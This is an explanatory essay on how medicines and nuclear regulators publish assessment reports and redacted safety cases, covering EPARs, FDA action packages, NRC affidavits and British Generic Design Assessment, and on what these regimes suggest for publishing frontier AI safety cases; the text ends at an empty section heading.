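# Public assessment reports and redacted summaries: what drug, device and nuclear regulation can teach frontier AI

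## What regulators keep confidential and what they publish

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and nuclear reactors base their decisions on long technical files that companies write, and most people never see those files whole. Each field releases some of the contents in its own way. In some, the regulator publishes a public assessment report, which describes the evidence it read about a product and its reasons for approving or rejecting it. In others, the company publishes its own documents with passages removed, or drafts a short summary that somebody else checks. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now write documents arguing that a model is safe enough to release, and they too must decide how much of the argument outsiders may read.

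### What a dossier contains

A dossier is the full confidential file that an applicant submits to a regulator. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a medicine submits its dossier to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a new drug application (NDA). The federal rule *§ 314.50 Content and format of an NDA* (eCFR) generally requires a summary, five or six technical sections, tables of patient data and samples of the drug. The technical sections cover subjects including chemistry and manufacturing, animal toxicology, clinical trials and statistics. The company must report every investigation it sponsored, including controlled trials it stopped early or never analysed in detail. When it updates the safety data during the review, it must include the case report form (the record of one trial participant) for each patient who died during a study.

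The file on a drug has several levels of detail. The most detailed level is the forms on individual patients. These are followed by tables, reports on whole studies, summaries across studies, and finally a discussion of why the drug's benefits exceed its risks under the conditions on the label. The FDA's reviewers can read every level, and much of the dispute over disclosure is about how many of them anyone else may see.

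A device maker's dossier covers the device's design, manufacturing, risk analysis and any clinical evidence. In the United States, the FDA reviews it. In the European Union, a notified body reviews it for all but the lowest-risk devices. Notified bodies are organisations, often private firms, that national authorities designate to check devices before they go on sale.

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States submits a Safety Analysis Report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* lists the contents: the design, comprehensive data on the site, and a discussion of hypothetical accidents and of the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. The NRC's staff review all this and write up their review in a Safety Evaluation Report. The two reports have confusingly similar names but come from parties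 with different interests, since the applicant wants a licence and the NRC's staff can advise against granting one.

Regulators take most of their evidence from the applicant. In *BWRX-300 GDA Step 2 assessment report conventional health and safety*, an inspector at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes a reactor design assessment based on the company's own safety documents. *Fragmented Transparency*, a comparison by de Boer, Morvillo and Röttger-Wirtz of the EU's disclosure rules for foods, pesticides and medicines, reports that the businesses applying for authorisation generate and submit the vast majority of the studies on which the agencies rely. Someone who reads only the regulator's text therefore gets the regulator's account of what the applicant reported about the experiments.

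### Why most of it starts out confidential

The reasons for confidentiality are mainly commercial. Studies are expensive to run, and de Boer and colleagues note that control over the data gives a company a substantial advantage in competitive markets such as pharmaceuticals. They point out that competitors file many of the requests for access to the agencies' documents.

*Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer advocacy group, describes a further, procedural reason for confidentiality in American law. Before approval, the FDA will not disclose even that an application exists, unless its existence is already public. The Freedom of Information Act, the statute under which Americans request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. As officials now interpret it, the exemption applies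 if the company keeps the information confidential and the agency has assured the company that it will do the same. The Department of Justice has advised agencies that silence at the time of submission counts as an assurance. If the FDA announced in advance that it would release everything except trade secrets, the exemption would not prevent it from doing so, but the FDA makes no such announcement.

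CSPI campaigns for more disclosure and has an interest in reading the law this way, though it concedes that for many items Congress might have to act too. If its reading is right, much of the confidentiality is the agency's own choice. CSPI also cites a study which found that 97.6% of what the FDA treats as confidential about new drug applications was already public in 2016, mostly through press releases or stock-market filings within a week of submission. That figure must concern basic facts, such as the filing itself, because companies don't publish full dossiers in press releases. It is therefore weak evidence on whether trial data should stay confidential.

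In the United States, by contrast, reactor applications are public by default. The NRC places the documents and correspondence about an application in its document database and public reading room, and under eCFR's *§ 2.390 Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* its final records are open unless an exemption applies. An applicant who wants a trade secret withheld must mark the pages and supply an affidavit that specifies the harm disclosure would cause. If the applicant doesn't mark the pages, the NRC may publish them.

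### Redaction and its grounds

Redaction means deleting passages from a document before releasing it. A redaction ground is a reason the rules allow for doing so. Three grounds recur in all these fields.

The commercial ground protects commercially confidential information. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, uses this term for information whose release would harm the owner's legitimate economic interests. British nuclear regulators use the same term. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2018) defines it as a trade secret, or other information that the company has indicated as such, whose disclosure would be likely to prejudice the company's commercial interests. This definition therefore depends partly on how the company labels its own information.

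Regulators can withhold information on security grounds if it could help someone cause harm, such as the details of a plant's physical protection. NRC staff must not put classified information, or the protected category known as safeguards information, into the document database at all, so a reader may find no document rather than a redacted one.

Patients' identities are removed from trial documents to protect their privacy, and officials' names can be withheld for the same reason. ONR (2024) published its assessment of the fuel and core of a Rolls-Royce reactor design with "Redacted" in place of the author's name, presumably to protect the author's privacy.

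All three grounds concern the harm that release might do, not whether the passage matters to the document's conclusion. A lawful redaction can therefore be material, meaning that the deleted content could change a reader's view of that conclusion. For example, a deleted trade secret may be the weak point in the case for the conclusion. Some regimes address this by adding a second step. After the NRC finds that a passage is a trade secret or confidential commercial information, the rule as published in the eCFR requires it to decide whether the public's right to know the basis for the proposed action outweighs the company's competitive concern. EU law on access to documents likewise sets aside the commercial exception when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

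### The choices in every disclosure regime

Whoever designs a disclosure regime has to make five choices. The first is who writes the public text. Applicants and officials have different reasons for leaving things out, because the applicant wants approval while the official may have a decision to defend. The second is how close the text gets to the raw evidence. The third is when it appears, since publishing while the decision is open invites comments that could change it, and after that the text can only explain what was decided. The fourth is what the writer may delete. The fifth is whether someone compares the redacted version with the full one, because otherwise readers must take the deletions on trust.

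The table shows how three regimes decide what to publish and what to keep confidential. The EU column draws on de Boer and colleagues, and the American column on NRC and the rule on withholding. The British column draws on ONR and on Rolls-Royce SMR, a reactor company that publishes its documents under Generic Design Assessment. In this voluntary process, the British regulators examine a reactor design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site.

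| Choice | Medicines in the EU | Reactor licensing in the US | Reactor design assessment in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the public text | The EMA | The applicant and the NRC, each its own | The applicant and the regulators, each their own |
| How far down it goes | An assessment report, with trial documents on request or on the EMA's initiative | The application and the correspondence about it | The applicant's major submissions |
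| When it appears | The report appears after the procedure ends | During the review | During the assessment |
| Grounds for deletion | Commercial interests, privacy, decisions still in progress | Trade secrets, privacy, national defence and several others | Commercial, nuclear security and export-control grounds |
| Who checks the deletions | The EMA, after consulting the company | The NRC, on the applicant's affidavit | The applicant deletes, in agreement with the regulators |

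Publishing more pages does not necessarily inform the public better. De Boer and colleagues argue that disclosure in such a technical field becomes a performance unless non-experts can understand it. To help with this, the British scheme has the applicant explain the design in plain language alongside the technical submissions.

### Safety cases, and how frontier AI differs

The British nuclear counterpart to the dossier is the safety case. ONR's *Safety cases*, the regulator's current guide for its inspectors, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. The term also covers all the documentation behind the argument. The dutyholder, the organisation responsible for the site, writes and owns the safety case and is its main user. Under the guide, the dutyholder should identify weaknesses in the design or in the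 case itself, explain how it is dealing with any important issue that remains open, and write so that an independent reviewer can follow. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced the guide as part of an effort to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents for running a plant safely, after years in which companies produced them largely to satisfy the regulatory process. Neither purpose has much to do with the public, so anyone who wants to publish a safety case has to adapt a document meant for other readers.

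In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed using safety cases for AI. A safety case has four parts: objectives that the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope in which this holds. In their example, the scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes test results and a report by outside experts who attacked the system. For models that do have dangerous capabilities, the developer would have to argue that safeguards work, or that the model will not use those capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues offered the example as an illustration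 and did not claim that such a case would be sound. They also report an objection raised in other industries, that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write or review, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

Few AI developers publish a complete safety case. Their reasons for holding that a model may be released or used are spread across several kinds of document, including system cards (accounts of tests and safeguards that accompany new models) and risk reports (periodic accounts of the evidence for and against serious risk from a developer's models). The term "deployment argument" refers to these reasons, wherever they appear.

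The larger difference is that an AI developer usually both argues for deployment and decides on it. In Britain, a company must obtain a site licence from the regulator before it installs or operates a reactor, as ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* explains. ONR can then set legally binding hold points that the company may not pass without its agreement. In most places no regulator licenses AI models, although a few recent statutes require developers to publish some of their reasoning. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues expected safety cases to be most useful at first for decisions inside companies, and saw publication in some form as a possibility for later. An official has usually read the pages a reactor company withholds from the public, but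 there may be nobody outside an AI company who has read the pages it withholds.

### Five views, and where they part

People who have thought about what to publish hold roughly five positions.

- The regulator should write and publish its own assessment, as the EMA does in its European public assessment reports.
- Britain's nuclear regulators have the applicant publish its own safety case and leave out only what it must.
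- Outsiders should get the underlying evidence, a demand that independent researchers made famous in their dispute over the trials of the influenza drug Tamiflu and that CSPI now presses on the FDA.
- Many drug companies defend confidentiality by default, on the ground that they paid for the data and that rivals would exploit them.
- Vetted reviewers, meaning outsiders who read the confidential version under agreed conditions and publish a verdict, should stand in for the public, a proposal whose supporters come largely from frontier AI.

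The positions can overlap. The British scheme combines an applicant's text with a regulator's. The NRC, despite its openness, may let outside contractors or the parties to a hearing inspect trade secrets under a protective agreement or order. This is close to vetted review, but the NRC's rule does not require the people who inspect the material to publish their conclusions.

The camps disagree on four questions of fact and judgement. The first is whether published assessments omit things that would change a reader's mind. If they rarely do, the case for releasing the raw evidence is much weaker. The second is how much disclosure harms companies or public safety, and so how much anyone needs to withhold. The third is when to publish, since publishing before a decision lets outsiders influence it but exposes unfinished work and may tip off competitors. The fourth is whether a regulator should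 publish its reasons when it turns a product down, or when the applicant withdraws before it can do so.

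## The view that the regulator should publish its own assessment

Medicines agencies have usually met demands for openness by publishing their own reasons. On this view, people outside the agency need to know how an expert with no stake in the product judged the evidence. They can't learn that from the dossier, because a company wrote it to win approval and few outsiders could follow it. EMA's *Transparency* presents the agency's reports in line with this view, calling them a unique tool among medicines regulators for describing the basis of EMA's opinions. EMA has published these accounts of its scientific assessments since its formation in 1995.

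Unlike an outside reader, an agency's assessors can question the company and wait for an answer before they recommend approval. They also see manufacturing details, which hardly anyone proposes to publish in full. Once the agency publishes its reasons, critics can compare them with what later happens to patients. The weakness is that the public must trust the agency to report the awkward parts of the file, including any that cast doubt on its own decision. EMA reduced this reliance somewhat in October 2016, when it also began publishing clinical data that companies submit. The FDA instead publishes its staff's working reviews.

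### How Europe turns an internal assessment into a public one

The European public assessment report, or EPAR, is required by Article 13(3) of Regulation 726/2004, the law under which a single authorisation covers the whole EU. The article, quoted in EUPATI's training text *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)*, requires EMA to "immediately publish" the assessment report of its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, with the reasons for a favourable opinion, after deleting anything commercially confidential. EMA must also add a summary that the public can understand, with a section on the conditions for using the medicine. A separate directive puts much the same duty on national agencies for the medicines they authorise themselves.

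An EPAR gives the reasons for the committee's recommendation to the European Commission, which makes the decision. Its core is the committee's internal report with passages removed. *Preparation of an initial European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)* (Kieffer, 2012) sets out the steps for EMA's staff. EMA may have adjusted the details since then, but the sequence shows how the company and the agency divide the work.

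1. The day after the committee adopts a favourable opinion, EMA sends the company the full report, with the statements of any dissenting committee members attached. The company has 15 calendar days to identify what it considers commercially confidential and to propose deletions or alternative wording, with a justification.
2. Between days 15 and 22, the official who leads the product team checks the proposals with a colleague and a section head. They should change the text only to remove confidential information or to correct factual errors and grammar.
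3. If the team leader doubts a proposal, staff review it internally, sometimes with the agency's lawyers, and tell the company the outcome by about day 25.
4. Around day 35, the committee's members receive a draft that shows the deletions and the reasons for them. They have ten days to comment.
5. If nobody comments, the committee has adopted the text by day 45. Otherwise it adopts a revised draft at about day 60.
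6. Staff produce a clean copy and strip out the names of the assessors and peer reviewers, along with all the annexes except any dissents. A manager confirms that no confidential information remains. EMA then waits for the Commission's decision and publishes within 15 days of it.

The company therefore proposes changes, and the agency decides whether to accept them. This is better than letting the company control the text, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. The committee sees the reason for each change, while the public gets a copy from which staff have removed the markup and comments, so a sentence reworded at the company's request may look like any other. The company can also correct what it regards as factual errors before publication, a chance that patient groups and independent scientists don't get.

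The procedure contains something like a test for material redaction. Staff consult the rapporteur (the committee member who led the assessment) if a proposed deletion would affect the report's scientific integrity, for instance by changing a data table. The test works only if the team leader recognises that the deletion matters. Otherwise, the rapporteur need not hear of it until the draft goes to the whole committee.

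### What the finished report contains

People use "EPAR" for both the committee's report and the set of documents that includes it. For a newly approved medicine, the set contains a plain-language overview, the approved instructions for doctors and patients, a list of the authorised versions of the product, and the public assessment report itself, with any dissents annexed (EMA, 2025). Since 2023 EMA has also published the main body of the risk management plan for every newly approved medicine, which describes the important risks, the measures to reduce them, and the information still missing.

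*Strategy for communicating benefit-risk decisions*, a comparison of several regulators' public documents, sets out the structure of the assessment report. The report opens with an executive summary and background on the procedure. A long scientific discussion follows, covering the medicine's quality, then non-clinical work such as toxicology, then the clinical trials. This section describes the studies before giving the committee's discussion and conclusions. The report ends with the balance of benefits and risks and the committee's recommendations. Someone who doubts the claimed benefit can therefore start at the recommendations, turn back to the section on the main trials, and look for the step where the committee went further than the results.

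The published version tends to omit the exchange between the assessors and the company. According to the same comparison, the complete internal report would have included the company's responses to EMA's questions. An assessor's questions are often the best sign of where the file was weak. If the published text includes only the settled answer, a point that was argued over for months can appear undisputed.

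EMA writes the overview for lay readers separately. Under the 2012 procedure, a medical writer at the agency drafts it from the adopted report and the product information, in time for the committee to see it alongside the report. It uses questions and answers to explain why the EU approved the medicine and how to use it. EMA's *European public assessment report* says the agency has changed the overview's format over the years but kept the same main principles. EMA publishes the overview in every official EU language. Under the procedure, staff order translations of the overview but not of the assessment report, which they finalise in English, so a patient who reads only Greek can read the conclusion but not the evidence for it.

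The people who read the longer document tend to be professionals. *Regulatory Information and Guidance on Biosimilars and Their Use Across Europe* reports interviews with people who work with biosimilars, close copies of biological medicines. Industry interviewees found EPARs especially useful for learning about competitors' products. The interviewees valued the reports but wanted fuller justifications, and felt they had to "read between the lines" to follow some of the reasoning.

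### What counts as commercially confidential

Article 13(3) requires EMA to delete commercially confidential information, but the legislation does not define the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2019) observed. This was an early and fair complaint about the system. EMA could not borrow a definition from national practice either. *Lack of proportionality*, an article on the public interest in clinical data, notes that the member states had broadly similar principles of confidentiality but no common definition. A company could ask for almost any deletion, and officials had no agreed standard for refusing.

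EMA responded by drafting principles for deletions and consulting on them. In its replies to comments, it promised to treat the makers of original and generic medicines the same way, and it revised the principles to stress that openness promotes public health. In March 2012 it agreed guidance with the Heads of Medicines Agencies, the network of national regulators. EMA's *European medicines regulators agree a common, Europe-wide approach* (2012) described the guidance as the first consistent European approach to identifying such information in an application.

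The current version is HMA/EMA (2024), guidance that both bodies adopted in December 2024. Its definition covers anything not already public whose disclosure may undermine the owner's economic interest or competitive position. Taken alone, that would be too wide, because it would cover the results of a large trial in which a drug fails to work. Disclosing those results can damage the owner's economic interest far more than disclosing a manufacturing recipe, but patients would want to know them.

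The rest of the guidance narrows the definition. Clinical and non-clinical information, and the regulator's assessment of it, is not confidential "per se". Regulators will consider withholding specific elements only in exceptional cases, and the owner must explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" undermine its position. The agency then examines the claim and decides. Companies have disputed how strong this explanation must be, including in the EU's courts.

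For manufacturing, the guidance separates the general from the detailed. The table gives some of its examples.

| Subject | Generally open | May be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Active substance | Its structure | How the company makes it, step by step |
| Finished product | The list of what it contains | Details of how the company developed the formulation |
| Testing | The types of test | Detailed methods and numerical acceptance limits, unless they follow a public standard |
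| Storage | Conditions and shelf life | |
| Impurities | | Which ones are present and how much of each |
| Contractors | Names of firms that ran the studies | Names of raw-material suppliers |

Most of these redactions seem sensible, since a doctor can judge a drug without knowing the temperature of the reactor. Impurities are a harder case because their identity and quantity can reveal the manufacturing process but can also matter for safety. If the passage on impurities is redacted, readers have to rely on the committee's conclusion that the levels are acceptable.

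When someone requests a document, the agency may still apply the public-interest override in EU access law, but a general appeal to transparency is not enough. The requester must give a specific reason, which is difficult to do for a passage they haven't read.

### What the EU reform changes

The EU has just replaced the law on which all this rests. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that on 25 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a new directive and a new regulation, which replaces Regulation 726/2004. The texts appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December, according to the Spanish news agency Europa Press in *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. They enter into force on 23 December, but most provisions apply only from December 2028.

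The changes that EMA has publicised shorten scientific assessment from 210 days to 180 and reduce the agency's committees for human medicines from five to two, keeping the one that adopts the assessment reports. Faster assessment need not shorten the preparation of the public version, which under the 2012 procedure begins only after the committee has given its opinion. Anyone who relies on Article 13(3) should check the corresponding text in the new regulation before the transition ends.

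### The American approval package

The US Congress gave the FDA a comparable duty in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. When the agency approves a medicine, it must post the "action package for approval". The deadline is 30 days after approval for a drug with a new active ingredient, and for other drugs it is 30 days after the agency receives a third request for the package under the Freedom of Information Act.

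The package consists largely of documents that FDA staff wrote to reach the decision. A medical officer assesses the trials, a statistician tests the analysis, a clinical pharmacologist looks at doses and how the body handles the drug, a toxicologist reads the animal studies, and a chemist examines manufacturing. Each discipline traditionally wrote its own review, but the FDA now combines many of them in an integrated template. The package also contains the labelling that the applicant submitted and, often, correspondence and administrative records.

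By law, the FDA's summary review must give the conclusions of each reviewing discipline, note the critical issues, and record disagreements with the applicant and within the review team, along with how the agency resolved them. It must also explain any refusal to agree with the reviewers' conclusions. The FDA must post the review within 48 hours of approval unless it needs redaction. The directors responsible for the decision then add their own document, in which they agree with the summary review or explain where they differ.

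Much of these papers' value comes from a short provision in the statute, which treats a scientific review as the reviewer's work and forbids both the reviewer and management to change it once it is final. A manager who disagrees has to write a separate memo, so both the argument and its result stay on record.

The duty to publish does not cover information exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, so the package omits trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. Officials face no comparable penalty for deleting too much, so they have an incentive to err towards deletion. Unlike its European counterpart, the exemption for commercial information has no override for a public interest in disclosure.

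### What each system lets a reader see

An EPAR gives the collective view of a committee, and EMA removes the assessors' names. An FDA package has many authors, and the agency lists the staff who took part in the decision and agree to be named. Anonymity may make assessors freer to be blunt, and it protects them from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the same person raised the same concern about several products.

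The European and American systems both publish dissent, but at different levels. In Europe, a committee member who votes against the majority can have a statement annexed to the report. An assessor who argued against approval but lost before the committee voted has no such statement in the report. The American rule covers disagreement within the review team, whose members spent the most time with the data.

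The FDA's material is also usually more detailed. Its statisticians routinely receive data on individual patients, rerun the company's analyses and include the results in their reviews. European assessors have mostly worked from analyses that the company supplied. But the FDA's material is long and repetitive, and a reader may have to go through several reviews of the same trial to work out which objection the agency took seriously. An EPAR puts the agreed account in one place and adds an overview for people who won't read the full report.

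The statutory deadline for publishing the assessment of a new drug is 30 days after approval for the FDA and about two weeks after the Commission's decision in Europe. The European period starts later, however, because EMA's committee has normally given its opinion weeks before the decision. In the meantime, EMA posts a short summary of the opinion on the Friday after the committee's meeting. The FDA's summary review, when it appears on time, gives far more of the reasoning within two days of approval.

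The heart drug ticagrelor, which AstraZeneca sells as Brilique in Europe and Brilinta in the United States, illustrates these differences because documents of both kinds exist for it. The main trial, PLATO, compared it with an older anti-clotting drug, clopidogrel, in more than 18,000 patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina. Over a year, 9.8% of those on ticagrelor died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 11.7% of those on clopidogrel. Among patients in the United States, however, those on ticagrelor did somewhat worse than those on clopidogrel.

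The dispute was about that reversal. It could have been due to chance, since the American group was small. American doctors also tended to prescribe more aspirin, and high doses might have weakened the drug's effect. A more troubling possibility was that something had gone wrong in how the trial was run.

The EU authorised ticagrelor in December 2010. The product information, part of the EPAR, came to advise against combining it with more than 300 milligrams of aspirin a day, because the drug's benefit in PLATO varied with aspirin dose. The European documents show that regulators judged the overall benefit convincing and thought the aspirin explanation strong enough to justify advice to doctors.

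The FDA approved the drug in July 2011, with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label, against maintenance doses of aspirin above 100 milligrams. Thomas Marciniak, a senior medical reviewer at the agency, had recommended against approval and complained that the company's data were incomplete, but his superiors overruled him. The FDA's approval package lets readers compare his objections with their reasons, and this record of the disagreement has no European counterpart.

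A European assessor may have had the same doubts, but readers of the EPAR would not know unless a committee member had taken them up and dissented. Outsiders could see from Marciniak's objections which parts of the evidence to examine, and researchers who later challenged PLATO drew on the FDA's reviews. The objections don't show that the approval was wrong, and his colleagues had read the same trial.

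## The view that the applicant should publish its own safety case with marked gaps

Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States expect the company to publish its own safety argument, and then publish their assessment of it. The reasoning is that a company that builds or runs a reactor is responsible for its safety, and so should show the public why it believes the reactor is safe. In *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), its guidance for reactor designers, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation promises to be open about both the company's submissions and its own assessments.

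When the company's safety case and the regulator's account of it are both public, readers can check whether the account is fair and look for claims the regulator left out. Deletions are also easier to notice in the company's own document, where a cut passage usually leaves a gap, than in a summary, which can omit the same point without any sign. However, the company is arguing for its product, its documents are very long, and it proposes the deletions itself.

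### How Britain assesses a reactor design

Britain's regulators began Generic Design Assessment in 2007, after a government energy review recommended settling design questions early, while changes are still cheap. ONR examines safety and security, and the Environment Agency, with Natural Resources Wales, examines radioactive waste and discharges. The company that submits the design pays for the assessment. The process has three steps under the 2019 guidance.

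1. In the first, which takes about a year, the company and the regulators agree on the scope, the schedule and the documents to come.
2. The regulators then spend about a year looking for any fundamental problem that would rule the design out in Britain.
3. Finally, they examine the detailed evidence for about two years, in samples.

If ONR is satisfied at the end of the assessment, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, valid for ten years. It can also issue an interim confirmation that lists the issues still to resolve, or refuse confirmation and publish its conclusions. A company may stop after the second step and receive a statement of what the regulators have found so far. None of these documents is legally binding, and whoever builds the reactor still needs a site licence.

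The company's publishing duties start in the first step. It must set up a public website with a way to comment, agree with ONR what the site will show once commercial and security-related information is removed, and agree how quickly it will reply to comments. It updates the site when its submissions change significantly. The regulators read the comments and replies and consider any relevant points, but they alone decide whether the design is acceptable.

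Official descriptions differ on how strict these duties are. According to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*, any company in the process is "required to set up a public comments process". The Office for Nuclear Regulation, on its page about the same design, says only that the company is "encouraged to publish detailed design information". In practice, a company must confirm that it will be open and engage with the public before the government admits its design to the process. Because the process is voluntary, a company can avoid these duties by not taking part.

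### What the companies post

The UK HPR1000 is a pressurised water reactor that the Chinese company CGN and the French company EDF intended to build at Bradwell in Essex. They put it through the process when there were still four steps. According to UK HPR1000's *The GDA process*, the companies submitted a preliminary safety report in the first step and new versions of three reports, on safety, the environment and security, in each of the next three. They posted the submissions on their website during the assessment, so readers could see how the argument changed between versions as the regulators questioned it. They also posted explanatory material, labelled as separate from the formal submissions. The assessment took five years and ended in approval on 7 February 2022.

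The final safety report has 33 chapters, including ones on the reactor core, severe accidents, human factors and decommissioning. The companies removed passages for commercial, security and export-control reasons. They explain on the page that lists the chapters, UK HPR1000's *Pre-Construction Safety Report (PCSR) V2*, that they "made judgements on areas to be redacted" in line with the guidance.

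### What the regulators publish in reply

British regulators sort their questions to a company by seriousness. A regulatory query is a request for clarification. A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve. A regulatory issue identifies a shortfall serious enough to block approval. ONR's guidance commits the regulators to publishing the observations and issues along with their assessment reports, after removing commercial and security-related information. The guidance doesn't commit them to publishing queries.

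The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024) is an assessment report on the second step of the design assessment for a small pressurised water reactor, which Rolls-Royce SMR plans to build largely from factory-made modules. Over 16 months, ONR's inspectors assessed 21 technical topics and sampled more than 900 submissions. They found no fundamental shortfall but raised two observations, one about the development of the safety case and the other about the analysis of how likely accidents are.

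The report also sets out what ONR didn't yet know. British law requires a company to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. The inspectors were satisfied with how Rolls-Royce SMR was approaching this duty, but wrote that they couldn't judge whether the design met it until the design and safety case were more mature. A reader who had only the company's text could easily have missed how provisional the regulator's approval was.

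In a later exchange, the Environment Agency objected to how Rolls-Royce SMR planned to show that its design used the best available techniques for limiting waste and discharges. The company's response plan, which is on ONR's website, repeats the agency's criticism that some planned actions had limited detail and that the company had not presented a clear and comprehensive plan for the remaining work. It then sets out what the company will do. European public assessment reports tend to omit this kind of exchange, so its publication is one of the better arguments for the British approach.

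### What the public asked

GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, recently completed two steps of the process. The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR* (2025) reports that the company's website received seven comments between December 2024 and the end of August 2025.

| Subject | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to support the company's work | 2 | The company referred the senders to its supplier pages |
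| Documents missing from the website | 2 | The company told the senders when it had posted them |
| Names of people at the company | 1 | The company declined to give them |
| Use of the reactor to make hydrogen | 1 | The company said a future operator would decide |
| Whether coolant always circulates without pumps | 1 | The agency does not report the reply |

Only the last comment challenged the technical case. The BWRX-300 relies on natural circulation, in which differences in density move water through the reactor, and the commenter pointed out that it might need pumps during some departures from steady operation. This was mainly a question for ONR, since the Environment Agency doesn't assess reactor safety. The agency reviewed all seven comments but didn't attribute any change in its findings to them.

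The agency's own specialists found a potential shortfall that no commenter had raised. The design mixed certain wastes that British regulators expect companies to keep apart, including used resins with different levels of radioactivity. The agency raised an observation, and the company had to produce a plan to address it. The company had also chosen not to bring design changes into the assessment, so even a very good comment could not have changed the design until the assessment was over.

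The public response to the UK HPR1000 was wider. UK HPR1000's *Common comment themes* groups the comments by subject but gives no total. One person asked why the design had no core catcher, a structure that holds molten fuel if it escapes from the reactor vessel. The companies replied that operators could flood the space around the vessel to keep the fuel inside, and pointed to the chapter on severe accidents. Other people asked about filters on the containment building, flooding as the climate changes, and cyber attacks. Many comments concerned Bradwell or whether Britain needed nuclear power, and the companies treated these as out of scope.

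The companies report that they answered every comment and shared them all with the regulators, but they don't mention any resulting change to the design or the assessment. The Environment Agency also ran a consultation on its preliminary conclusions from January to April 2021. This let critics address the regulator directly, which matters because someone who distrusts a company may see little point in writing to it.

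Questions to Rolls-Royce SMR have been similarly general. The company's *Have your say* answers frequent ones, such as whether the reactor can burn mixed uranium and plutonium fuel and whether it is a scaled-up submarine reactor.

There is thus no sign in these three cases that a comment changed an assessment. Publication may still make a company write more carefully, and some people use a document without commenting on it. But it would be wrong to call the comments process a second review of the design, because hardly anyone has used it that way.

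### How an American applicant marks its deletions

The American method makes each deletion easier to see. Under the NRC's rule on withholding, 10 CFR 2.390, the affidavit that supports a deletion must come from the owner of the information or, if the owner is a company, from an officer or senior manager whose job includes reviewing such claims. It must show where each passage is and address the points that the NRC will weigh:

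- whether the company has kept the information confidential
- whether companies customarily do so, and for what reason
- whether the company gave it to the NRC in confidence
- whether it is available from public sources
- whether disclosure would substantially harm the company's competitive position, given what the information cost to produce and how hard a rival would find it to obtain.

The company files two versions of the document. The proprietary version is complete, with the confidential passages in brackets. The public version is identical except that the brackets are empty. Westinghouse, which designs reactors and supplies fuel, follows each bracket with small letters that refer to reasons in its affidavit. For example, "a" means the passage reveals a distinctive process or method, and "c" means it would save a competitor money or improve the competitor's position. The affidavit is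 public, so a reader can look up the reason for a gap.

The following passage is invented, but it follows Westinghouse's style:

> Comparison with [      ]ᵃ,ᶜ tests shows that the model overpredicts coolant flow by up to [      ]ᵃ,ᶜ per cent. The safety analysis therefore reduces the calculated flow by [      ]ᵃ,ᶜ per cent.

Much of the text is still readable. The company tested its model and found that it overpredicted the flow, an error in the dangerous direction because it makes the reactor look better cooled than it is. The company then applied a correction, but the reader can't tell whether the correction is as large as the error, which is what matters most for safety. All three deletions may be legitimate trade secrets, but two of them are material redactions.

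If the NRC rejects a confidentiality claim, it must give its reasons and at least 30 days' notice before it releases the document. During that time the company can usually withdraw the document. Withdrawal protects the secret but leaves the staff without evidence that the application may need, so a company has some reason not to insist on a weak claim. Separate provisions cover security-related information, which the NRC began to withhold much more widely after 2001.

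### The staff's safety evaluation

To fill a gap like the one above, the reader has to turn to the NRC staff's Safety Evaluation Report, which largely follows the order of the applicant's own safety report. For each subject, the staff describe what the applicant proposed, identify the regulations that apply, explain what they checked and state their conclusion. If they need to cite a trade secret, they publish a version with the same kind of brackets. In the invented example, the reader would look for a sentence in which the staff confirm that the correction covers the error.

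The staff's written questions and the company's answers generally go into the public database too. This is especially useful for topical reports, in which a company seeks approval for a method it can then cite in many applications. After approval, the company issues a final edition that includes the staff's evaluation and usually the questions and answers. Readers of the public version can then follow the company's argument, the staff's challenges and the decision in one document, with the same information removed from each part.

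The review of a small reactor from the American company NuScale shows why both texts are needed. NuScale's application was about 12,000 pages long, and NRC staff completed their evaluation in August 2020. They found the design acceptable overall but left three matters unresolved: radiation shielding in part of the plant, possible leakage through a gas-monitoring system, and whether the steam generator's tubes would withstand oscillations in the water flow. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts independent of the staff, also reviewed the design. The NRC certified it in January 2023 and left all three matters for a later applicant to settle.

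NuScale's application gave a complete argument for the design, but a reader would have needed the staff's evaluation to learn where that argument had failed to persuade the staff. The evaluation described the three problems, but anyone who read it alone would have had to rely on the staff's description of NuScale's case.

### The first cut and the unread pages

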